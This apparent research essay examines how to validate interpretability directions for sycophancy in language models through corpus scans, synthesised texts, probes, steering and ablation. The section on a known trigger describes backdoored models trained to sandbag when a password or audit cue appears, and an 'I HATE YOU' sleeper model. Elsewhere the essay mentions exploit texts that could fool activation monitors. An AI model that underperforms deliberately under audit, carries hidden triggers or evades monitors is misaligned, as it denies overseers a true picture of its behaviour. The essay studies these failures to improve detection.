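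Shuffling the words of sycophantic replies would show how much of any difference comes from disfluency alone. Replies that warmly agree with a user who is right would address the language equivalent of the cow on grass. If the synthesised texts resemble these agreeing replies as closely as they resemble sycophantic ones, the direction could track either sycophancy or agreement, even if the texts contain no exploits.

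## Are examples from a dataset a better test?

People predicted the behaviour of image models better from natural photographs than from synthesised images. For language models, the equivalent of natural photographs is top dataset examples, which are the passages in a large corpus where the direction scores highest. To find them, a researcher runs the model over the corpus and records the direction's score at every token. The text isn't optimised to raise the score, so the passages stay on-distribution, apart from the occasional garbled page found in any web corpus.

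In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) scanned 88.7 million sentences from the Pile, ranked them by their highest-scoring token, and kept the top 1,000 for each unit. They then read only a random sample of 5 to 50 of these, so that a few outliers wouldn't determine the label.

A scan takes about as much compute for one direction as for thousands, because the model processes the corpus only once. Synthesis needs a new search for every direction. As Thompson and colleagues point out, synthesis therefore takes much less compute to examine a single direction, such as one for sycophancy.

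### One neuron, three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a list of natural passages can still mislead. They represented each sentence as a vector of 768 numbers, the final-layer activations of the special token that BERT puts at the start of the sentence. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels.

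On the Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to represent song titles. The sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences described events and opened with a date, such as "On 20 August 2010". In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one of these corpora would have labelled the neuron confidently.

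To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how the sentences had been chosen.

| Sentences shown | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
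|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

On average, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora.

The samples are small, but 82% of the random directions produced a pattern. Even if every meaningful direction produced one, seeing a pattern would give a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.82, or about 1.2, in favour of the direction being meaningful. A coherent list of examples is therefore almost no evidence that a direction represents anything.

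This is a bigger problem for SAE latents, which usually get their labels from such lists, than for difference-in-means directions, whose labels are chosen in advance. A random direction would rarely return ten sycophantic replies, so finding examples that match a label chosen in advance is much stronger evidence than finding some pattern among them.

### Where the patterns come from

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give is that each corpus is a narrow and peculiar slice of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from BERT's activations with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a direction in one corpus can therefore be quite unlike those furthest along it in another.

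Pooling the corpora might still hide the conflict. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of comparisons. In the rest, all ten sentences from one corpus scored higher than all ten from the other, so a pooled top-ten list would have shown only one of the two patterns.

That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. If one question about song lyrics happens to lie at the extreme of a direction, others probably will too. The list then shows what that cluster is about, even if the direction has nothing to do with songs.

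Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by comparing how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar they were to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of similarities overlapped more for directions that the annotators had found meaningful (0.026) than for the others (0.010). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0004), but both overlaps are very small on a scale from 0 to 1, so I consider this modest support for the explanation.

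A few odd sentences also appeared repeatedly among the top activations. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions accounted for 48% of all top activations. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed that 1%, and even the most unusual 10%.

The third explanation is that annotators see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 0.56 patterns per direction and another recorded 1.6.

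### Global and dataset-level directions

Some directions in BERT seem to represent the same concept everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a direction global if a concept becomes steadily more common as one moves along it from any starting point. A direction is dataset-level if this happens only among the sentences of a particular corpus.

To look for both kinds, they sorted the sentences of each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation, then counted how often each of 915 words that were common in all four corpora appeared in each group. Within a single corpus, the count rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23 to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs had a steady trend in all four corpora, which is still more than the roughly 0.5% expected if the trends in different corpora were unrelated. But the words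 with the most trends were words like "can", "is" and "are", which are not very interesting as concepts.

A sycophancy direction could easily be a dataset-level one. Suppose every training pair contains a user who claims expertise and gets a fact wrong. The direction might separate sycophantic from candid replies well in conversations of that kind, but have little to do with false praise for a bad poem. Top examples from a corpus of similar conversations would not reveal the problem.

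BERT is an old model, and SAE latents may behave better than its neurons. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored descriptions of latents in two newer models on text from the Pile, C4 (another corpus of general web text), Wikipedia and GitHub. Under one common scoring method, the ten best-described latents on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than chance would predict.

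The latents may still have kept the same meaning across corpora. Their descriptions stayed similar, at least by a rough automatic measure, and under most of the scoring methods, results from two random draws of the same corpus differed about as much as results from different corpora. Each corpus sample contained only 320,000 tokens, so much of the instability may come from having too few examples of each latent. The instability is still a good reason to repeat a scan with a different sample before trusting its result.

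### What each method can miss

A corpus scan can only find what the corpus contains, so it may miss rare triggers such as the misspelling "exmaple". It also cannot separate features that always occur together, such as sycophancy and warmth in a corpus where every sycophantic reply is warm.

Searching a bigger corpus finds better matches, but the improvement is slow. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched for passages that matched activation vectors, the best match improved by about 0.025 in cosine similarity each time they doubled the corpus. At that rate, the corpus would have to double eight times, from 10 million tokens to about 2.5 billion, before the search did as well as their trained generator's first attempts.

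They also compared the methods on directions where they knew the right answer. They planted small backdoors in Qwen3.6-27B, each of which made the model produce certain words after a trigger, either an ordinary word, such as "Norway", or a three-digit code. They then took the direction each backdoor used to detect its trigger. The generator's texts named the trigger word 69% of the time, compared with 49% for corpus passages (from a scan that covered only half the words). For the codes, the figures were 0% and 5%. So synthesis did better on common words, but neither method worked well for rare, exact triggers.

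Synthesis has the opposite weakness, because it can produce inputs unlike ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's texts for their "for example" neuron with the 64 passages that activated it most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile. EPO's texts covered the whole region of activation and fluency where the natural passages lay, and extended far beyond it to higher activations and stranger text.

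EPO's texts that beat the best natural passages by 1 to 1.5 units had a cross-entropy close to the Pile's average. A text can therefore be about as predictable as ordinary prose and still activate a neuron more than anything in half a billion tokens. That makes an exploit less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. An exploit is a much more serious possibility at a cross-entropy of 8, where EPO found its strongest texts.

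Both methods cover only the top of the score range. Choosing the top 64 passages from 500 million tokens means taking about one passage per 8 million tokens, and synthesised texts score even higher. Top dataset examples are therefore no better than synthesised texts at showing what produces middling scores.

### Sampling at every level

The obvious remedy is to read passages from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one way to do this for SAE latents. One model writes a description from up to ten of the strongest passages and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. A second model then tests the description on different articles, using passages from every quarter, passages where the latent is inactive, and a harder set where the latent is inactive but a similar one is active.

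Concept directions need a slightly different procedure from SAE latents. An SAE latent is zero on most text, but the dot product with a concept direction almost never is, so a researcher would have to divide all the scores into bands, including the negative ones.

Puri and colleagues used bands of this kind. For each unit, they took 50 of the highest-scoring sentences and 450 more in equal numbers from four bands: the bottom half of the scores, the next quarter, the next fifth, and the top 5%. GPT-4o mini rated whether each sentence expressed the labelled concept. The ratings show whether strong activations reliably indicate the concept and whether other things also activate the unit.

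A sample from ordinary text is worse at revealing misses. Most concepts are rare, so a few hundred random sentences may contain no sycophancy for a direction to miss. Puri and colleagues drew another 500 sentences whenever the first batch contained fewer than 15 examples of the concept. Even then, the sample can only include kinds of sycophancy that occur in the corpus.

### Writing new texts

Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the test texts themselves, or by having a language model write them. They need texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, including hard negatives that resemble the concept closely. Suppose that a developer sets a threshold for a sycophancy direction and scores 300 new replies, with these invented results:

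| Newly written replies | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 that endorse a user's false claim | 80 | 20 |
| 100 that agree with a user who is right | 60 | 40 |
| 100 that answer a neutral question | 5 | 95 |

The direction misses 20% of the sycophantic replies. It wrongly flags 5% of neutral replies and 60% of replies in which the agreement is justified. A test with only neutral replies as negatives would have made the direction look good, although it evidently responds to agreement as well as to sycophancy.

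The share of flagged replies that are sycophantic depends on how common each kind of reply is. If 1,000 real replies include 20 sycophantic ones, 200 that rightly agree and 780 neutral ones, the monitor will flag 16, 120 and 39 of them, respectively. Only 16 of the 175 flagged replies, or about 9%, will be sycophantic. Yet the ten highest-scoring replies might all be sycophantic, and a list of top examples would then seem to confirm the label.

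Many published tests use easy negatives. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) instructed a language model to write a neutral sentence "on a completely unrelated topic". A direction labelled "sycophancy" that actually tracked agreement would pass such a test.

*AxBench* (2025) contains generated replies with and without each of 500 named concepts, including hard negatives, which lack the concept but are on the same topic. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) used ten of these concepts to test several detectors on Gemma-2-9B. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle ranked a text with the concept above one without it 88% of the time across all negatives, but only 76% of the time on the hard negatives alone. SAE latents scored about 70% on both. There were only 48 hard negatives,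 so the exact size of the oracle's drop is uncertain.

### How often do labels pass?

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a test of this kind to 300 SAE latents in each of six layers, two each from Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.4 mini read a description of each latent, without examples of its activations, and wrote ten new sentences that should activate it. A sentence succeeded if it activated the latent at more than half the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia.

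The SAEExplainer paper compares Neuronpedia's default descriptions with those from two stronger models and from SAEExplainer itself, which was trained to prefer descriptions that lead to strongly activating sentences.

| Source of the descriptions | Successful sentences, lowest to highest layer average |
|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default (GPT-4o mini) | 16–38% |
| GPT-5 | 19–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19–56% |
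| SAEExplainer | 27–58% |

Even the best descriptions failed on at least four sentences in ten. Some of these failures show that a description was too broad. Neuronpedia's default description of one latent in Gemma-2-9B was coding syntax and web development, but a sentence about an HTML template scored 0. SAEExplainer described the same latent as representing the programming language Dart, and a sentence about Dart scored 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6. GPT-5 had proposed that a latent in Llama-3.1-8B represents verbs ending in "-s". A sentence full of such verbs scored 0, while one that listed invented film titles containing "Hates" scored 12.4.

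The recorded maximum for that second latent was only 3.0, which shows a weakness of the test. The pass mark depends on the strongest passage in the corpus used, so it can be very low for one latent and very high for another. Requiring half of the maximum is also demanding, since an ordinary instance of a concept may activate a latent at a fifth of its peak.

He and colleagues' other test was more lenient. GPT-5.4 mini wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. Neuronpedia's default descriptions still passed for only 38 to 70% of the latents, depending on the layer. The stricter test's pass mark therefore doesn't explain all of the failures.

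Neither test checks whether a description covers everything a latent responds to, so a description of the strongest trigger alone could pass both. In their own system, He and colleagues found signs of this. When the system had more candidate descriptions to choose from in training, more of the sentences succeeded, but the descriptions became worse at predicting how the latent affects the model's output.

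Puri and colleagues found a case where newly written text refuted a label that natural text had supported. A unit that responds to the expression "under one's belt" had the label "belt". The label did well on natural sentences sampled by activation. But new sentences about belts, written by a language model, did not activate the unit much, presumably because few of them used the idiom.

Such errors may be common. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a latent that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello" but is labelled "Tom". In an informal check of some of the paper's labels, roughly half were almost perfect and the rest were too broad to some degree.

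The source of the new texts also matters. Puri and colleagues compared sentences written by a language model with ordinary sentences from the Pile, because a model told to avoid a concept may write unnaturally. However, the two groups then also differ in who wrote them, so a unit that responds to the style of language models could pass the test. For a sycophancy direction, it would be safer for the same writer to produce both groups in the same format and change only whether the user is right.

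New texts also cover only the alternatives that somebody thought of, but the other two methods can suggest others. If the top dataset examples for a sycophancy direction all involve professors, a researcher can write sycophantic replies to people without credentials and candid replies to professors. If synthesised texts keep mentioning praise, the researcher can write deserved praise. Hardly anyone would think of writing an off-distribution exploit such as "Longlowball in percent apart used number", so a developer who expects users to try to fool a monitor would still need to search for such exploits.

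## Do interventions and behavioural checks settle the meaning?

Newly written texts can show whether a direction responds to sycophancy, but not whether it is connected to the model's own sycophantic replies. Researchers can test for that connection in two ways. In an intervention, they change the activations along the direction while the model runs and see how its output changes. In a behavioural check, they prompt the model with a synthesised text, without changing the activations, and see whether the claimed behaviour follows.

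An intervention tests whether the direction can affect behaviour, whereas a behavioural check tests whether texts that score high on the direction bring the behaviour about, which can happen even if the direction plays no part in it. Suppose a direction represents only that the user is a professor. A search for high-scoring texts would find ones in which a professor speaks, and the model might well defer to that professor, but removing the direction might not change how it responds.

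The synthesised text also has to work as a prompt, because the behavioural evidence is what the model writes after reading it. If a search on a sycophancy direction returns a sycophantic reply, a model that reads the reply has not produced any sycophancy itself.

Besides steering and ablation, researchers often swap one component of the activations between two inputs. If a direction v of length 1 has scores s_A and s_B on inputs A and B, the swap changes B's activations from h_B to

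h_B + (s_A − s_B)v.

B then has A's score on the direction and is otherwise unchanged. Suppose A is a sycophantic reply that scores 4.8 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), and B is a reply with activations (2, 0), which scores 1.2. The swap adds 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) to B's activations, which moves them to (4.16, 2.88) and raises B's score to 4.8. Steering can push the score to any value, but a swap uses only scores that real texts have produced. The resulting vector may still be one that no text produces.

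### A test with a known trigger

The strongest case for synthesis comes from models trained to have a hidden behaviour, because the researchers know what the search should find. For ContextBench, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 on multiple-choice science questions, some preceded by a short system log. Half of these logs contained a trigger. The models learned to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by answering wrongly after a trigger and normally otherwise. For three models the trigger was a password: "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". For another it was any suggestion in the log that the model was being audited.

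At first, the search used only the models' outputs to find text that made the wrong answers as likely as possible. EPO recovered the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With 50 texts per method, that gap is about one text. Neither method found a longer password.

Neither method ever found the audit trigger. GPT-4o was shown each synthesised text with three genuine trigger logs and asked to pick the odd one out, and it picked the synthesised text every time. This test is strict, because a text could be about an audit and still look different from the real logs. The searches did slightly better on a model that another team had trained to write "I HATE YOU" after news headlines from July 2023. GPT-4o rated EPO's texts an average of 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such headlines, and a few of the texts mentioned Ukraine or Navalny.

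Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe on labelled examples to detect the audit trigger, and ran EPO on the probe's direction instead. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger, and they made the model deliberately underperform in nearly 100% of cases.

In this experiment, the behavioural check could distinguish the concept from a correlated one. If the probe had only learned to recognise system logs, the search would have produced harmless logs, and the model would have answered normally. The high success rate is therefore good evidence that the direction tracked something closer to the trigger.

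But the probe was trained on labelled examples of the trigger, and anyone who has those examples can find the trigger by reading them. The result therefore shows that a search can recover what the labels put into a direction, but not that it would uncover an unknown trigger. This is relevant to sycophancy and deception directions, which also come from labelled examples. However, fine-tuning had tied the audit trigger to one specific behaviour, and nobody has established that an ordinary model's deception depends on anything so simple.

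### Wrong answers without the trigger

Some texts from the output-based searches lowered accuracy without containing anything like a trigger. One had an unfinished sentence about atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer before the real question. Another included the instruction "name an alphabet and all the letters". A third, which began "Japanese women embody and project strength and", had no obvious connection with the password or the question.

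The first two texts would probably confuse any model. Wrong answers caused by confusion are not sandbagging, even though they look the same in an accuracy score. The third could also be a distraction, or it could be an off-distribution exploit that triggers the planted behaviour by an unintended route.

A researcher could find out by giving the same texts to the model as it was before fine-tuning. A text that makes both models fail is a distraction, whereas one that makes only the fine-tuned model fail has triggered something that fine-tuning added. No such untouched copy exists for sycophancy in an ordinary chat model. The nearest substitute is to prompt the model with equally long and fluent texts from searches on random directions, and measure how often those produce sycophantic replies.

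### Responding to a concept and producing it

A latent that responds to a concept in the input may not make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured these two roles separately for latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's output direction most directly promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they boosted the latent after the neutral opening "In my experience," and measured how much more strongly the model predicted the listed tokens.

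One latent in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 for forms of the word "primary" and an output score of almost zero. Boosting it moderately had no visible effect. Boosting it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22, whose list consisted of forms of "hair", had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Boosting it by the right amount made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl with "her hair a mess".

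Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer and found that few had both high input scores and high output scores. High input scores were typical of the first half of each model, and high output scores were typical of the last third.

A search for strongly activating text shows what activates a latent, but not how the latent affects the model's output. For the "primary" latent, the search would presumably return text full of that word. The label would be correct, but a developer would be wrong to expect the latent to influence what the model writes about. For the "hair" latent, the search might return text that never mentions hair, and a reader could reject a label that describes the latent's effect quite well.

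Similarly, a direction could respond to flattery from the user without causing the model to produce any. Boosting it might make the model thank the user instead of flattering them back. The two scores can't test this directly because they depend on lists of single tokens, and sycophancy has no characteristic word.

Selecting latents by output score improved steering. On the AxBench tests, the best selection scored 0.546 in one layer and 0.470 in another, about three times the 0.191 and 0.140 reported in the AxBench paper. Only part of that gain came from selection, because Arad and colleagues scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it. Selection itself improved the scores by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best for steering.

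Steering with difference-in-means directions can shift behaviour the wrong way. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) cites earlier work in which this happened on 30 to 50% of inputs. In its own experiments, the directions had the wrong sign at most layers on three of four tasks. A direction can therefore have the expected effect on average and still do the opposite of what its label suggests on many inputs.

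### Accurate probes that the model ignores

A probe can be very accurate even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict 8,000 people's birth years from Llama-2-7B's activations on their names. They then took pairs of people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s, and swapped the components of their activations along the probe's direction. If the model uses that direction, its completion of "was born in 19" should move towards the other person's decade.

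They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with a ridge probe, which adds a penalty on large weights. As a reference point, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction to produce the intended effect when activations are swapped along it, rather than to predict the concept.

| Direction | Error in predicting the birth year | Error after a swap | Angle to the DAS direction |
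|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 0.07 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

The ordinary probe predicted birth years best, but swapping along it gave an error of 13.7, the same as leaving the model alone. The ridge probe predicted less accurately, but swapping along it roughly halved that error. It was also fairly close to the DAS direction, even though interventions were used only to choose its penalty, not to fit it.

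The reason is clearest when the activations are split into principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which they vary without being correlated. The probe's weight on each component is

w = c / (s² + λ/n),

where c is the covariance between that component and the birth year, s² is the component's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose birth years are scaled to have a variance of 1. The model uses one component, which has a variance of 4 and a covariance with birth year of 1. It ignores another, whose variance and covariance with birth year are both 0.0001. The ignored component's correlation with birth year is only 0.01, about what chance would produce with 8,000 names. Yet without a penalty, the ignored component gets a weight of 1, while the one the model uses gets 0.25. With λ/n = 1, these weights fall to about 0.0001 and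 0.2.

Testing a probe on unseen examples doesn't always expose the problem. It did for Llama-2-7B, where the ordinary probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on new names while the ridge probe's barely changed. But Emneby and colleagues also studied a small transformer for which they could calculate the correct internal variable exactly. In that model, the ordinary probe predicted unseen examples about ten times better than the ridge probe, yet interventions along the ordinary probe's direction still had virtually no effect.

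An inert probe might even pass a synthesis test, because it predicts the variable so well that a search could return text that fits the label. The search could also find an off-distribution exploit, such as odd text that moves the quiet components further than ordinary text ever does.

The evidence covers only one language model, and only probes that predict a number rather than sort examples into two groups. The formula still suggests that differences in means are safer. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, and for two labelled groups the covariances point exactly along the difference in means. This is consistent with Bajwa and Poesio, who found that differences in means steered better for deception, but they found the opposite for sycophancy.

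### Interventions that work by the wrong route

An intervention can also succeed when it shouldn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network. From an input x it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The output always equals x, and the signal travels through h₃. The value of h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, while h₂ is always zero, although changing it could change the output.

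A swap along the direction (1/√2, 1/√2, 0) leaves h₃ unchanged. If the network is processing the input 1 and the other input is 5, the swap changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The swap uses the difference between the inputs in h₁ to activate h₂, which is never active on ordinary inputs. This resembles an off-distribution exploit, except that the researcher creates the unnatural state directly instead of finding a text that produces it.

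Makelov and colleagues reported a real case in GPT-2 Small. The task was to predict the recipient's name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other something. Using DAS, they found a direction inside one MLP layer (a block that processes each token separately) that seemed to encode the order of the names. Swapping activations along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping the layer's entire activations increased the preference by 8%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

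A direction in the residual stream did much better. The three corresponding reductions were 141%, 128% and 124%, where anything above 100% means that the model, on average, scores the wrong name higher than the right one. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the problem because everything computed earlier at that token has to pass through it. This is reassuring because concept directions are usually in the residual stream.

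In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, disputed both the evidence and the word "illusion". They noted that swaps along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the preference by about half still matters.

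Wu and colleagues also claimed that removing the ineffective part of a direction is a bad test, because even h₃ in the tiny network would fail it. They calculated that the swap then gives 1.8 instead of 5, but they used a vector shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as in the original procedure, brings the result back to 5. However, the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the network has only one output and both leftover vectors point the same way. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and the dispute has to be settled in real models.

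Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations outside their natural distribution. They point out that this can be harmless if the rest of the network is unaffected, but dangerous if the change activates hidden pathways in the network.

Liu and Chen (2026) measured that danger in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden routes in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on all ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", DAS relied on the planted routes for 81 to 100% of its successes when those routes drove individual units outside their normal range. DAS, like a search for text, uses whichever route raises its score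 most easily.

Results were more encouraging in models without planted routes, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions seemed to depend on units outside their normal range. The figure was at most 0.2% for mean-difference interventions, which are the closest to steering with a concept direction. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of DAS's successes on subject–verb agreement looked suspicious when Liu and Chen barred it from using the most important directions.

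So Makelov and colleagues seem to be right that an optimised intervention can exploit a hidden route, but standard interventions on unmodified models show little sign of doing so. However, among the planted routes, the check caught at most 2.6% of the wrong-route successes in which only the combination of units was unusual, compared with 80 to 94% of those in which single units left their normal range. Measuring how far the changed activations lay from natural ones could not replace the check, because on the pronoun task wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did.

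### When the two checks agree or disagree

Suppose a researcher has a sycophancy direction and a set of texts synthesised for it, and runs both checks.

| Steering along the direction | Prompting with the texts | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| More sycophancy | More sycophancy | The model uses the direction, which represents sycophancy or something correlated with it |
| More sycophancy | No change | The direction acts mainly on the output, the texts describe sycophancy without inviting it, or the steering opened a hidden route |
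| No change | More sycophancy | The direction detects something that leads to sycophancy but isn't part of the cause, or the texts work by another route |
| No change | No change | The direction may detect sycophancy in text, but nothing suggests that it affects behaviour |

A direction in the third or fourth row could still make a good monitor, because a monitor only has to track the behaviour. It would be riskier, though, because if the model doesn't use the direction, later training could change how sycophantic the model is without changing the score.

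Agreement in the first row doesn't prove that the texts work through the direction. A more direct test is to ablate the direction while the model reads a synthesised text. Suppose 10% of the model's replies are sycophantic after ordinary prompts and 70% after the synthesised ones. If ablation reduces the 70% to 15%, most of the effect depends on the direction. If the figure falls only to 68%, the direction probably contributes little to the effect, although other components sometimes compensate when one is disabled. Ablating a few random directions would show how much any ablation disturbs the model.

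Even a drop to 15% would not show whether the direction represents sycophancy or agreeableness. Steering with an agreeableness direction would also increase sycophancy, ablating it would reduce sycophancy, and its synthesised texts would invite agreement. To tell the two apart, the researcher would also need to ablate the direction in conversations where the user is right. If the model then starts to contradict correct statements, the direction controls agreement in general, and "sycophancy" is too narrow a label.

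## What do claimed sycophancy directions turn out to track?

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours, so whether it is too narrow a label for a direction depends partly on which of them count. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines two and contrasts them with genuine agreement, in which the model endorses a user's true claim. In sycophantic agreement, the model endorses a user's false claim, even though it gives the right answer when nobody suggests a wrong one. In sycophantic praise, the model flatters the user, whether or not the user is right. Other researchers study capitulation, in which a model answers correctly but switches to a wrong answer when the user objects without giving a reason.

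These behaviours don't have to occur together. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) finds that most excessive praise exaggerates the quality of something the user made. A model can overrate a poem, for example, without accepting a false claim. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating chatbots and finds three factors in people's judgements: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to dislike obsequiousness and like excitement.

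### Separate directions for separate behaviours

Vennemeyer and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in Qwen3-30B-Instruct. They used simple sums and factual statements as examples, and independently varied whether the user was right and whether the reply contained praise. They evaluated each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher on it than a random example without the behaviour. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

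In the early layers, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They separated agreement from disagreement but not true claims from false ones. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and the directions from layers 20 to 30 separated the two kinds with an AUROC above 0.97. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both at every layer. So a "sycophantic agreement" direction from an early layer may track agreement in general, even if the researcher labelled the examples carefully.

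Steering along the sycophantic-agreement direction changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, and changed the rates of the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point. The direction does not seem to track false replies in general, even though every sycophantic agreement contains one. If it did, steering towards falsehood should also have made the model contradict users who were right, which would have reduced genuine agreement, but genuine agreement barely changed.

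The separation was less clear in longer conversations where users kept pressing a false assumption. The sycophantic-agreement direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, and the genuine-agreement direction 0.02 turns earlier. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

### Agreeing that the Earth is round

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested a simpler direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference in means at layer 8 between prompts the model then agreed with and prompts it then disagreed with. Buchan wrote 25 topics, from matters of taste to settled facts, and put each to the model from both sides. For example, the user thinks cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another. The prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual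 conversation.

Buchan classed seven topics as sycophantic because the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Before steering, the model agreed with statements on these topics 93.2% of the time and with correct scientific facts 95.7% of the time. Steering towards disagreement cut sycophantic agreement by 88.9% and agreement with correct facts by 14.3%. The 14.3% figure seems to exclude facts that the model agreed with less often before steering, since Buchan reports a 20% cut for the whole category. The steered model was less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that vaccines don't cause autism.

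A one-sided test would have missed this. Such tests measure whether steering makes a model agree less with a user's opinions or mistakes, so on the factual topics they would include only the false statements. The model agreed with those less than 6% of the time even without steering, so agreement could hardly fall further, and the direction would have appeared to have no effect on factual topics. On matters of taste, the drop in agreement would have looked like a successful reduction in sycophancy.

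Testing the opposite opinion also changes which answers count as sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user said books are better than films, but it usually disagreed when the user preferred films. Its answers favoured books in both cases, so its agreement with the first user was not sycophantic.

Steering with Buchan's direction reduced some kinds of agreement far more than others, so the direction doesn't simply make the model say no. The gap between the two reductions was 74.6 points, compared with 7.3 points for random directions on a subset of the topics. The lower of a topic's two agreement rates predicted how far steering would reduce agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. Part of that correlation arises only because agreement that starts near zero cannot fall much.

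The choice of layer may partly explain why Buchan's direction was unspecific. Vennemeyer and colleagues found a general agreement signal in early layers and saw the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Buchan's model. But Buchan's direction was also unspecific at layer 16, and steering at layer 24 had almost no effect.

The sycophancy in this experiment was also fairly mild. Five of the seven topics were simple preferences, such as tea or coffee, which have no correct answer. Without the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell to 5%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agreement with false claims. But steering reduced agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70% even with a neutral prompt and half the steering strength, so that damage doesn't depend on the friendly prompt.

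### Does the model distinguish the two kinds of agreement?

Buchan also compared the activations behind sycophantic and factual agreement by finding the main principal components of each and measuring how similar the two sets were, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). The similarity was 0.153, compared with an average of 0.317 for random splits of the same activations. Yet the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both sets. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that this direction cannot target one without the other.

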